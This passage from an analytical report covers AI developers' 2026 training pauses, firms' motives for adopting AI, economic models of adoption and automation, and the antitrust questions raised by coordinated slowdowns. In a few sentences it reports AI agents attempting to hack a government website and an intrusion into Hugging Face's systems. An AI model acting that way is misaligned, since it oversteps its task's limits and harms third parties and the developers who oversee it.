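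The actual loss should be smaller than that calculation implies, because Anthropic's smaller experiments will make up for some, but only some, of the delay, according to UA.News. The commercial cost will become clearer only when customers can compare the next model with what rivals have released by then.

### Whether rivals slowed too

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some training in August. They had both suffered incidents, so this may have been two similar reactions to similar problems. It does not show that one company slowed because the other had. New models also continued to appear throughout the pauses, as these release dates from Reuters, AFP, Bloomberg, 9to5Mac and other outlets show:

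| Period in 2026 | What a developer was holding back | Models released or announced |
|---|---|---|
| 7–28 August | OpenAI: some training and internal use of its latest models | Meta's Muse Glimmer (10 August), xAI's Grok 4.6 (12 August), a test version of DeepSeek's V4 Flash (21 August) |
| 31 August – 3 September | Anthropic: had reported a pause of several weeks in its riskier training environments | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 (1 September), Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (2 September), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (3 September) |
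| 20–30 September | OpenAI: training and use of its most capable models with tools, and the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September), Google's Gemini 4 Argon (30 September) |

The companies that paused training continued to release models. OpenAI began offering GPT-6 Astra to selected customers six days after it restarted its largest reinforcement learning run. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 the day after it described its own pause. A company can sell a finished model while it delays training another, so customers may not notice a training pause for months, and rivals have little immediate reason to respond.

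A release during a rival's pause is also weak evidence that a company exploited the pause. Developers prepare launches well in advance, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 before OpenAI announced its broad September pause. Stronger evidence would be that a company brought a launch forward or moved computing power from safety to capabilities, but the companies have not published that information.

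OpenAI published its proposal for capability limits within hours of Anthropic's November announcement, but UA.News's account of the proposal includes no matching delay. However, Grande (2026) reports that the leaders of both companies argued for tighter rules that day, citing their own recent pauses. If other developers respond to the delay itself, their response may be visible only in their training plans for early 2027.

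### Who confirmed the pauses

Outsiders confirmed some of the incidents. Hugging Face detected the intrusion into its own systems about a week before OpenAI took responsibility for it. The research group Transluce reported in September that AI agents had tried to hack a Canadian government website, although it did not confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI. But the public evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic paused particular training runs comes mainly from the companies' own statements.

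The shelved GPT-6.1 Astra is a partial exception because reporters learned of it from inside the company. Outsiders can see that the company did not release the model, but not whether safety was the only reason. It would have been easier for the company to give up a model that also performed poorly or cost too much to run.

Confirmation might improve, since Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. They might be able to confirm that the large training run had not started. But the length of the delay depends on when the run would have started under the old standard, and evaluators would find that difficult to determine.

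### How well the record fits the prediction

Competition does not always prevent restraint. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all held back work or releases without waiting for an agreement that bound their rivals. Anthropic announced its November delay less than two weeks after its stock-market listing, when it had new shareholders to satisfy.

The record seems to better fit a weaker form of the prediction, that competition limits how much restraint developers will promise and how long they keep it up. OpenAI left itself room to lower its standards if a rival was careless, and Anthropic withdrew an unconditional promise because its competitors might not stop. The training pauses whose length is known lasted weeks, and neither company stopped selling its existing models during them.

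In February 2026 Anthropic gave up a commitment to stop training under certain conditions, but in November it delayed training anyway. This is why a company's promises should be judged separately from its conduct. Without the pledge, the decision to hold back depended more on the judgement of whoever was in charge. Rivals can rely less on that kind of restraint, so it is less useful for persuading them to slow down too.

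A company's restraint may also depend on being ahead of its competitors. The legal scholar Stavros Gadinis made this point about Anthropic's decision to restrict its Mythos model earlier in the year, and the human experiment weakly supports it. The first Claude is a partial counterexample, since Anthropic was a small company when it held the model back, and ChatGPT appeared before Anthropic was ready to release it. Losing that head start did not ruin Anthropic, which later became one of the most valuable companies in the world. A delay could set a developer back further now if its best model also speeds up its research.

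The recorded cases are a poor sample for estimating how often safety takes priority over speed. Companies have more reason to publicise a pause than a skipped test, and outsiders would probably never hear of a developer that considered waiting and decided against it. The cases also cluster in a few months when incidents were frequent and employees and the press were paying unusual attention.

The evidence against the prediction would be stronger if a developer held back a profitable model while a rival overtook it, with no recent accident to explain the decision and with outsiders able to confirm it. Anthropic could come close to this in January. If a competitor releases a much stronger model before then and Anthropic still extends its delay, the extension would be better evidence than the original six-week delay.

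## Why firms adopt AI quickly, and when that is too fast

Most companies that use AI buy access to models rather than build their own, and developers race partly to win that spending. Buyers may hurry because they expect AI to cut costs, fear that a rival will use it better, want to satisfy investors, or have a chief executive who insists on it. The reason matters because a firm that adopts AI to save money can stop if the savings don't appear, while a firm that fears falling behind may carry on for as long as its rivals do.

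### What managers say about their motives

The survey that comes closest to separating these motives is in BCG's *As AI Investments Surge, CEOs Take the Lead* (2026). BCG, a consultancy, asked 640 chief executives which statement best reflected how they felt about investing in AI. In every region, more of them chose confidence than pressure:

| Chief executives in | Confident AI will pay off | Pressured to act or risk falling behind |
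|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 44% | 26% |
| United States | 52% | 23% |
| France, Germany, Italy and Spain | 61% | 19% |
| Middle East and Africa | 63% | 15% |
| Japan | 70% | 20% |
| Greater China | 73% | 8% |
| India | 76% | 3% |

BCG suggests that Western executives may feel more pressure because Western investors watch short-term results more closely, but it did not test this. Chief executives also have a reason to describe their own strategy as confident, and BCG found less confidence among lower-ranking managers.

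Tech.co's *Study* asked more than 1,000 executives and managers where the pressure to use AI was coming from. Among businesses using AI, 58% cited competitors, and some also named investors. The question's wording implied that there was pressure, so the 58% figure probably overstates how often fear of rivals was the main motive.

Firms most often say they use AI to cut costs. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people from May and June 2026. About 80% of those whose organisations used AI said efficiency was an objective. Outside a small group with the best results, just under half named growth, and a similar share named innovation. But a firm may want lower costs because its rivals are cutting theirs, so these answers cannot fully separate the wish to save money from the pressure to compete.

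Executives may also adopt AI quickly to protect their own jobs. Half of the chief executives in BCG's survey thought their job depended on getting AI right in 2026. More than half of the other executives thought the chief executive or the board should resign if a poor AI strategy lost the company market share, according to the World Economic Forum's *CEOs are all in on AI but anxieties remain* (2026). Hale's *'CEOs are staking their jobs on AI'* reports that about three-quarters of 900 chief executives surveyed by the software company Dataiku felt pressure from their boards to show a return on AI. BCG and Dataiku both sell AI products or services, so they benefit if executives feel that adopting AI is urgent.

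If these answers are honest, an executive might adopt AI even when the expected return is modest, because losing customers by waiting would be harder to excuse than gaining nothing from a technology that the rest of the industry also adopted.

Some executives pass the pressure on to their staff. Shopify told all its staff that it expected them to use AI well, and Coinbase fired engineers for not taking up AI tools, according to *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026).

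### How many firms use AI

Most American firms still don't use AI. Between December 2025 and May 2026, 17% to 20% of firms used it, and 20% to 23% expected to within six months, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Older figures from the same survey are not comparable because in November 2025 the bureau stopped asking about AI in "producing goods or services" and began asking about "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026). Under the old question, the share of firms using AI grew by 68% in the year to September 2025, according to Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026).

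The Census figure counts a corner shop and a large bank equally. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which uses data from the same survey, finds that the 18% of firms using AI around the end of 2025 employed 32% of workers. Among very large firms in information, finance and professional services, 50% to 60% used it. But the paper also finds that 57% of adopters used AI in three or fewer business functions. Allen reports a separate survey in which about 41% of individuals said they used generative AI for work, so some people probably use it at firms that don't count themselves as adopters.

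In the McKinsey survey, nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisation regularly used AI. Over a third of respondents worked for organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue. Such organisations are a tiny fraction of all firms, so the two surveys are compatible, but McKinsey's is weak evidence about the typical business.

### What adopters have gained so far

More large firms are scaling up their use of AI agents, but the share of organisations reporting higher earnings from AI has stayed about the same. In McKinsey's survey, 40% of respondents at organisations with over $1 billion in revenue said they were scaling up agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. Across organisations of all sizes, 37% of respondents attributed some improvement in operating earnings to AI, about the same as the year before. That figure includes improvements of any size, so it would not change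 if firms that already benefited began to benefit more. Individuals were more positive, with 80% saying AI made them more productive.

He and colleagues followed a software company that had ordered its staff to become more productive. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before accepting. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers and compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI.

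The company neared its target only in the tenth month. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and then kept growing with use. With strict controls for company-wide changes, the estimated gain was about 50%. He and colleagues regard the case as an upper bound, because the company paid for the tools without limiting their use.

Each reviewer had to handle about twice as many changes. Automated tools soon reviewed more changes than people did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, so quality did not visibly fall. But the company's target was based only on accepted changes, so managers could have met it without noticing that people were checking less of the code.

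*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) examines what happens after programmers write code. It compares more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing and managing code, with similar developers from a year earlier. Using all three generations of AI coding tools raised the number of saved code changes by 180%, the number of projects by 50% and the number of software releases by only 30%. The paper also found more new apps in four app marketplaces, but no increase in total use of new apps.

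Their explanation is that people remain a bottleneck. Someone still has to review the code and decide what to release, and extra code is a poor substitute for that work. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between the two, a measure of how easily one can replace the other, at 0.25, which is low. In a simplified one-stage version with equal weights, this means:

output = (½ × code^(−3) + ½ × human work^(−3))^(−1/3)

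If both inputs start at 1 and AI triples the amount of code, output rises by only 24%. Even unlimited code would raise output by no more than 26% unless people reviewed more or AI took over reviewing too. The study leaves out most software that companies write for their own use, where the benefits could be larger.

### Whether the benefits are merely late

Firms seem to be adopting AI before its benefits are proven. BCG asked the 2,360 executives in its survey what they would do if AI brought no satisfactory financial return within 12 months. Only 6% would cut back, while 70% would broadly continue as planned and 24% would commit more resources. In Deloitte and HKU's *AI Adoption in Enterprise*, a survey of more than 100 executives, nearly half reported returns below expectations, but leaders planned to keep investing.

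Defenders of this spending can reply that new technology often pays off late. He and colleagues cite research on the computers that firms bought between the 1970s and 1990s, which raised productivity only once firms had also reorganised work and trained people. In their own case, developers took about nine months of use to double their output, which fits this pattern. In McKinsey's survey, nearly three-quarters of the organisations with the best results had fundamentally redesigned how they worked, compared with a quarter of the others. This is weaker evidence, because the best group had only 92 respondents and McKinsey defined it by the gains they reported.

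This reply seems reasonable for now, because after a year an investment that will never pay off looks much like one that is slow to do so. The difference will become clear only if earnings improve as firms reorganise. If the share reporting any benefit were still 37% after several more years of rising spending, a lag would be a much less plausible explanation.

A firm that buys AI too early mostly wastes its own money and can usually stop. Adoption is a bigger problem for society when it harms other people or when the firm can no longer reverse it.

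### Adopting gradually while the harms are uncertain

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how fast an economy should adopt a technology that might turn out to be harmful. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new one may have a hidden danger, such as a use for large-scale disinformation. If the danger appears, some of the sectors that have switched will be unable to switch back. A sector should adopt when:

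extra output now > μ × λ × η × (loss if the sector cannot switch back)

- μ is the current probability that the danger exists.
- λ is the rate at which it would appear if it does exist.
- η is the chance that the sector would be unable to switch back.

Each year without a disaster lowers the probability that the danger is real, μ. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, μ starts at 20%, and a real danger would take 20 years on average to appear. By their formula, μ falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster. Sectors where a disaster would do the least harm should therefore adopt first, and those where it would do the most harm should adopt last.

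If a new technology could cause damage of one to five times a sector's output, and it grows 0.6 percentage points faster than the old one, full adoption should take about 40 years. The formulas imply that no sector should start in the first 18. These dates are not a forecast for AI, since they depend partly on the assumption that the new technology starts no better than the old one, so early adopters would gain almost nothing.

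If the new technology grows 1.8 points faster, adoption should take almost 60 years. Faster progress justifies slower adoption here because the potential damage grows with the technology's abilities, and because most of the benefit lies far in the future, so a short delay loses little of it. When the potential damage is small compared with the benefits, faster progress justifies faster adoption instead.

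Firms adopt too early when they bear only part of the damage. Suppose a sector could cause damage worth four times its output, but its firms would bear only half of that damage. Acemoglu and Lensman's formulas imply that, with the slower-growing technology, the sector should wait about 40 years to adopt, but its firms would adopt after about 29.

### Why one rule for every sector may not be enough

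A tax on AI use would delay adoption, but in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a tax at the same rate in every sector cannot change which sectors adopt first. Suppose a social media platform could cause 4 units of damage and would bear 1 of them itself, while an accounting firm could cause 2 and would bear both. Society would want the accounting firm to adopt first because it could cause less damage. But the platform has less to lose, so it adopts first at any uniform tax rate. A tax high enough to make the platform wait would delay the accounting firm longer than necessary.

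A uniform tax can work if the sectors that could do the most damage would also bear the most damage themselves. Otherwise, the tax has to differ by sector, or a regulator can bar the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until it has a good safety record and let the others choose whether to use it. Acemoglu and Lensman show that some version of this ban always improves on having no rule. But the regulator needs some idea of which uses are most dangerous before the harm happens.

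Their model also assumes that people learn about the danger at the same rate whether or not anyone adopts the technology. They acknowledge that early use might teach people about the danger, in which case adoption in a few sectors would be a useful experiment. Gans (2024) also studies how fast to adopt AI when its harms are uncertain, and *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) combines learning by waiting with learning by doing. The distinction matters for AI because developers can find some faults by testing a model before release, but an effect on students' learning or on the job market may appear only after many people have used it.

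### When competing firms automate away their own customers

A firm can also adopt too fast for its industry's own good. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, start from the fact that workers are also customers. When a firm replaces a worker with AI, it keeps the whole saving in wages. The worker then spends less, but that loss is spread over every firm in the industry. The share of jobs that each firm automates, and the share that would maximise the firms' joint profit, are:

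each firm's choice = (s − ℓ ÷ N) ÷ k

best joint choice = (s − ℓ) ÷ k

- s is the saving from automating one job.
- ℓ is the industry's lost sales for each worker replaced.
- N is the number of firms.
- k measures how quickly jobs become harder to automate.

Take seven firms with 100 jobs each, and use the values from one of Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's examples, with the wage set at 1:

1. AI does a job for 0.3, so each replacement saves 0.7.
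2. A displaced worker recovers 30% of her lost wage from other sources and spends half of her income on the industry's products. The industry therefore loses 0.5 × 0.7, or 0.35, in sales.
3. The firm that replaced her bears a seventh of this loss, which is 0.05.
4. With k at 1, each firm automates 65 jobs, because 0.7 − 0.05 is 0.65. Together the firms would do best at 35 jobs each, because 0.7 − 0.35 is 0.35.

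The profits explain why no firm stops at 35:

| Jobs one firm automates | Jobs each of its six rivals automates | Change in that firm's profit |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | 35 | +6.1 |
| 65 | 35 | +10.6 |
| 35 | 65 | −2.9 |
| 65 | 65 | +1.6 |

A firm earns more by automating 65 jobs, whatever its rivals do. When all firms do so, each loses about three-quarters of its possible gain, and workers' income falls by 45.5 per firm instead of 24.5. This is a prisoner's dilemma like that of the two developers, and more competition makes it worse. Two firms would each automate 52.5% of jobs, and a very large number of firms would each automate 70%. The best joint choice stays at 35%, which a single firm would choose because it would bear the whole loss of sales.

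In this example, a tax of 0.30 on each automated job would bring every firm back to 35. A tax on profits would not, because it takes the same share of profit however many jobs the firm automates.

The result depends on what happens to displaced workers. If they found better-paid jobs, automation would increase demand and firms would automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think this unlikely at present, because workers displaced in the past have usually suffered large and lasting losses of income. Their basic model also assumes that owners spend none of their profits in the industry, but they find that relaxing this assumption does not remove the problem. They measure welfare by profits and wages, which leaves out customers' gains from lower prices. In the basic model, prices fall while output stays the same.

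There is little sign yet of job losses on this scale across the economy. In February 2026 the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff, and its chief executive said AI had made many of the roles unnecessary. But only 14% of McKinsey's respondents at organisations using AI said it had helped reduce their total workforce over the past year, compared with the 32% who had predicted this in 2025. For the coming year, 39% expected a reduction. This may also prove too high, but firms could still begin cutting jobs because they expect their rivals to.

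### How adoption speeds up development

Spending by adopters gives developers more money for their next models. Sixty percent of McKinsey's respondents expected to raise their AI investment over the next year. BCG's respondents expected their organisations to spend about 1.7% of revenue on AI in 2026, up from 0.8% in 2025. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, that would be $170 million, up from $80 million. Developers would receive only part of this money, since BCG's figure also covers staff training, data systems and outside advisers.

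Some of this money used to go to other suppliers. In McKinsey's survey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because it could build the same thing with AI coding agents. Each such decision moves work from a software seller to an AI developer's model. About a fifth of organisations restrict their use of AI because of running costs, which limits this shift to some extent.

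Better models then lead firms to use AI more. Demirer and colleagues find that the effects on coding grew with each generation of tools and followed the timing of major model launches. At a company studied by He and colleagues, the share of pull requests labelled as AI-made rose from almost none to about 90%, with the steepest increase after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The company was also expanding its use of the tools at the time, so the new model may not have caused the increase. If it did, Anthropic had a strong commercial reason to release the next one quickly.

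That company also switched its main tool from Cursor to Claude Code within months. Its programmers had come to depend on AI, but not on one supplier. When customers can switch this easily, a head start is worth less, but an AI developer also has to keep releasing competitive models to keep its revenue.

Dependence on AI in general is harder to reverse. A company that has dismissed its code reviewers, or let their skills decline, cannot quickly go back to checking code by hand. In Acemoglu and Lensman's formula, doubling the chance that a sector cannot switch back doubles the ideal tax on its use of AI. Kulveit and colleagues' account of gradual disempowerment depends on a similar loss of alternatives. A government might hesitate to withdraw a dangerous model if hospitals, banks and its own offices relied on it. Those customers would also have reason to oppose any rule that took the model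 away.

None of these studies measures how much faster developers move when adoption rises. Slower adoption might have little immediate effect on training, because investors fund much of it in the hope of future sales. Slower adoption would matter more if it lasted long enough to make investors doubt those sales.

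## Whether developers can lawfully agree to slow down

In several of the race models, developers would slow down if each could be sure that its rivals were doing the same. An agreement could provide that assurance, but competition law restricts agreements between rivals. When Amodei set out his three steps for pacing in September 2026, he expected some kinds of coordination to need "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions", according to the law firm Holland & Knight.

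### How American law treats agreements between rivals

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade in some way, so the Supreme Court reads the section as prohibiting only unreasonable restraints. Courts have two ways of deciding whether a restraint is unreasonable.

Courts condemn some agreements "per se", meaning without examining their effects. Agreements between rivals to fix prices, rig bids, divide up the market or produce less usually fall into this category, and a good motive is no defense. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers in Washington, D.C., refused to take on poor defendants until the city raised the lawyers' fees. They argued that higher fees would improve the defendants' representation, but the Supreme Court condemned the boycott anyway.

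Courts weigh most other agreements under the "rule of reason". In *Ohio v. American Express* (2018), the Supreme Court described three steps:

1. The plaintiff shows that the agreement substantially harms competition, for example through higher prices or worse products.
2. The defendant shows that the agreement also has a benefit for competition, such as a better product.
3. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less harmful arrangement would have brought the same benefit.

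An agreement to slow development looks like a restriction of output because better models are a large part of what developers sell. Someone who pays $20 a month and expects regular improvements gets less for the money if every developer agrees to improve its models more slowly. Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat such an agreement as a limit on the quantity, quality or pace of production. If the court found that the agreement did nothing else, it would be unlikely to uphold it on safety grounds.

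Developers could reply that courts condemn only familiar kinds of agreement outright, and that an agreement between rivals to slow down to avoid a disaster is not familiar. This might persuade a judge to apply the rule of reason, but their safety argument could still fail. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional society had barred its members from competitive bidding, on the ground that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court held that rivals cannot defend a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful. Advocates of pacing make a similar argument when they say that competition leads developers to take too little care.

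Some safety benefits would still count. If a common test makes a coding agent less likely to delete a customer's files, the customer gets a better product. Benefits to strangers whose computers the agent might attack are harder to include in the analysis. In the terms used earlier, the law can count better direct alignment as a benefit but seems much less able to count better social alignment.

### Four possible defences

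How much protection the developers have depends on what they agree to do. Suppose that four of them are considering three arrangements:

- In a test exchange, they share the methods and results of their safety tests, and each decides alone what to do about them.
- Under a release test, they promise not to release any model until it passes a common test of whether it hacks computers outside its task.
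- Under a training cap, they promise not to increase the computing power of their largest training runs by more than half in a year.

One defence is that the restriction is "ancillary", meaning it serves a legitimate joint project and is reasonably necessary to it. For example, developers who build a test together might promise to keep its questions secret, because models could otherwise be trained on them. The project must have a purpose other than the restriction, so the developers could not describe slowing down together as their joint project.

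Standard-setting is a second defence. Courts usually judge product standards under the rule of reason, because a common standard can help buyers compare products and trust them, but they are also wary of abuse. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit had packed a fire-safety association's meeting with people who voted against approving plastic conduit, a competing product. The Supreme Court refused to give them antitrust immunity.

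The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives a third, partial defence. It guarantees the rule of reason to qualifying joint research ventures and, if the members notify the government, limits damages to the plaintiffs' actual loss instead of the usual three times that loss. However, the Act does not protect agreements that restrict the sale of products the venture did not develop, or that restrict members' other research, unless the research restriction is necessary to protect confidential information.

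Developers can ask the government for its view of a proposed agreement in advance. The Justice Department can issue a business review letter, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares responsibility for antitrust enforcement, can issue an advisory opinion. Neither prevents customers or rivals from suing.

Here is how each defence would probably apply:

| Defence | Test exchange | Release test | Training cap |
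|---|---|---|---|
| Ancillary restraint | Good for secrecy rules that the exchange needs | Possible if the wait lasts only as long as testing requires | Poor, because no joint project needs the cap |
| Standard-setting | Good if the developers publish common test methods | The best defence, especially if an independent body runs the test | Poor, because the cap limits research and does not describe a safe product |
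| Research and Production Act | Good for joint research on testing | Covers designing the test, but probably not the promise to withhold models | Excludes limits on members' own research |
| Government clearance | Likely | Uncertain | Unlikely |

A 2014 statement by the Justice Department and the FTC is a precedent for allowing the test exchange. It explained that companies could usually share technical details of cybersecurity threats without raising antitrust concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cautions that the statement does not necessarily cover coordination on the pace of development, capabilities or release dates.

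The release test is the hardest to judge. Developers would be safer legally if any company could take the test and each remained free to release a model that failed. But that freedom would remove much of the assurance that made the agreement useful. A test so strict that no model passed for a year would work much like a training cap.

Of the three, the training cap is the closest to the common rule in Gan's model and the hardest to defend under antitrust law. Companies might still be able to use section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which gives them an antitrust defence for certain voluntary agreements that the government sponsors for national defence. The attorney general must first find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would reasonably achieve the agreement's purpose. The administration would also have to sponsor a slowdown, which President Trump opposes.

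### The European fine for limiting cleaner technology

European competition law also covers agreements about technical progress. On 8 July 2021 the European Commission announced fines totalling €875 million for the Volkswagen group and BMW, in a press release titled *Commission fines car manufacturers €875 million for restricting competition in emission cleaning for new diesel passenger cars*. Daimler also took part but paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel.

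The carmakers' diesel cars removed harmful nitrogen oxides by injecting a urea solution called AdBlue into the exhaust. At technical meetings between 2009 and 2014, the carmakers agreed on the size of the AdBlue tanks and how far a car should travel between refills. They also exchanged sensitive information, so each knew its rivals would not try to clean emissions better than the law required. The Commission had never before based a cartel decision solely on limits to technical development, without price-fixing or division of markets.

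Pacing would be meant to protect the public, whereas the carmakers avoided competing on something that would have benefited public health. Legally, the training cap most resembles the carmakers' conduct, because it limits how much each company can improve its product. A release test sets a minimum for safety and leaves developers free to exceed it. But if developers also agreed not to do more than pass the test, they would be repeating what the carmakers did.

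The Commission also told the carmakers which parts of their cooperation were acceptable, including a standard filler neck for the AdBlue tank and joint work on dosing software. Test exchanges resemble this kind of cooperation. European law allows some restrictive agreements if they bring benefits that consumers share, the restriction is indispensable, and enough competition remains. A cap that bound every leading developer would be hard to justify under the last condition.

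A US precedent dates from 1969, when the Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment. The case ended in a settlement.

### The suit over the calls to slow down

Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California on 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei published his essay. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, in breach of section 1. According to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, the plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent other paying subscribers nationwide. They say the slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable, and they want triple damages and a court order against the alleged agreement.

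The plaintiffs accept that AI may need to slow down for safety. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that they object to a "shortcut" that replaces each company's own responsibility with collective restraint. They argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", which is close to the Supreme Court's reasoning about the engineers.

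According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the plaintiffs' evidence consists almost entirely of public statements and press reports. They treat Amodei's essay as the offer and his rivals' support as acceptance. Two days after the essay, Altman said OpenAI need not wait for an antitrust exemption. The next day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs argue that Amodei's request for a waiver shows the companies knew of the legal risk, and that they went ahead anyway.

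Lehane's statement seems to be their best evidence, because it describes actual contact between rivals. But he may have been describing lawful safety work. Altman's remark is also ambiguous. It could mean that OpenAI planned to ignore the law or to do only what the law already allows.

The plaintiffs so far have no internal documents or confidential witnesses. Executives who endorse pacing have not necessarily promised to train more slowly, and the plaintiffs need evidence of such a promise. Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), they must allege facts that plausibly suggest an agreement, not just that the companies behaved alike. If their complaint meets that standard, they can demand the companies' emails and meeting notes, which may matter much more than anything the executives posted online.

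They would also have to show that the agreement harmed them. OpenAI's pauses began in August, before Amodei's essay, and followed an incident at OpenAI itself. Anthropic and Google announced new leading models within two weeks of the lawsuit. These facts don't rule out an agreement, but they make it harder to show that subscribers received worse models because of one.

SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and invoke arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed on 27 October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). The judge refused to let the company separate itself, according to a 16 November report (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). This procedural ruling, the latest reported in the case, does not settle whether the companies made an agreement or whether it was unlawful.

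### Attempts to obtain an exemption

Congress could remove the legal risk by exempting certain agreements from antitrust law. Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence policy bill earlier in 2026. But Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reported at the start of December that no new laws had followed Amodei's September essay.

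The companies may want more than the senators offered. Amodei publicly asked for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". But in October, Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. A waiver for conversations would cover the test exchange and perhaps talks about a release test, but not necessarily a binding cap.

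The administration's response was mostly hostile. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson, giving his personal opinion, said on 15 September that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulations (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Mondaq quotes him as saying that the combination "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect established companies from competitors.

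Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more open to cooperation on safety. He thought existing law could allow it, and he offered a meeting to any leading developer with a concern. Mondaq also mentions reports that the department is considering updated guidance. Jonathan Kanter, who previously ran the division, agreed that legitimate safety work needs no exemption because antitrust law does not forbid it.

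Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption, though many wanted guidance from the agencies. One warned that new technology might soon make rules written by Congress obsolete, whereas an agency could easily amend or withdraw its guidance. Another pointed to a long history of industries using safety as a pretext for standards that reduced competition.

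Guidance would probably be enough for a test exchange, but it seems insufficient for a training cap, because subscribers could still sue for triple damages whatever the agencies thought. Developers also can't rely on informal encouragement from officials. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that the government had known and approved of their scheme to raise prices, and the Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity.

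The same problem could arise under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories agreed to meet regularly and establish safety standards, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The president's support for those meetings would not make it lawful for the companies to agree on a pace of development at them.

### Whether a slowdown would protect the leading companies

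Smaller developers object that a slowdown would keep today's market leaders ahead. David Bellamy works at the Institute of Foundation Models, which is backed by the United Arab Emirates, and estimates that its model is about six months behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic. WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* reports that he told NPR that in an industry-wide freeze, "whoever has the strongest model today is going to dominate the market share". Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, said that a privately coordinated slowdown would lock in the advantage of those with the most computing power, capital and distribution.

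Former FTC commissioner Alvaro Bedoya fears that smaller rivals would have to sell themselves to a leading company or close. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, in the Washington Monthly, though they also discuss how to structure safety talks in the meantime.

Axios reports that David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, made a related charge, calling Amodei's plan for federal legislation "regulatory capture" because large developers can absorb the fixed costs of compliance and startups can't. If, for example, the rules cost every developer $20 million a year, OpenAI would spend about 0.04% of its annualised revenue of roughly $50 billion on compliance, while a startup with sales of $100 million would spend 20%.

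The cost argument is strong against rules that apply to everyone, but much weaker against rules that apply only above a high capability threshold. Axios notes that safety advocates have long pointed out that small models can be dangerous too, especially if people can download and modify them. An exemption for small companies would therefore need to depend on what their models can do, since a company's size is a poor guide to the danger.

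Bellamy's argument also depends on who has to slow down. If everyone stops, his institute stays six months behind. If a frontier limit halves the leaders' speed while his institute continues at its old speed, it catches up in a year. It would then reach the threshold and face the same limit, but it would no longer be behind. The risk of losing their lead is probably one reason some leaders would want an agreement to cover as many competitors as possible.

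It is hard to tell whether the leading companies are sincere, and their sincerity does not settle whether the proposal is good, since a rule can protect the public and also make its supporters richer. The details matter more, particularly who writes the limits and who has to obey them. According to Tom's Hardware, the Chinese state newspaper China Daily complained that the companies had drafted the rules of their club before announcing the guest list.

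Mondaq recommends that companies define any collaboration narrowly, restrict exchanges of sensitive commercial information, keep making their own decisions, and check whether the arrangement would exclude competitors. These safeguards suit a test exchange well but a training cap poorly, because a cap is meant to stop each company from choosing its own pace. The more relevant protections for a cap would be having a public body set the limit, basing thresholds on capability, and including an expiry date so that the government has to reconsider.

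### What developers can do without an exemption

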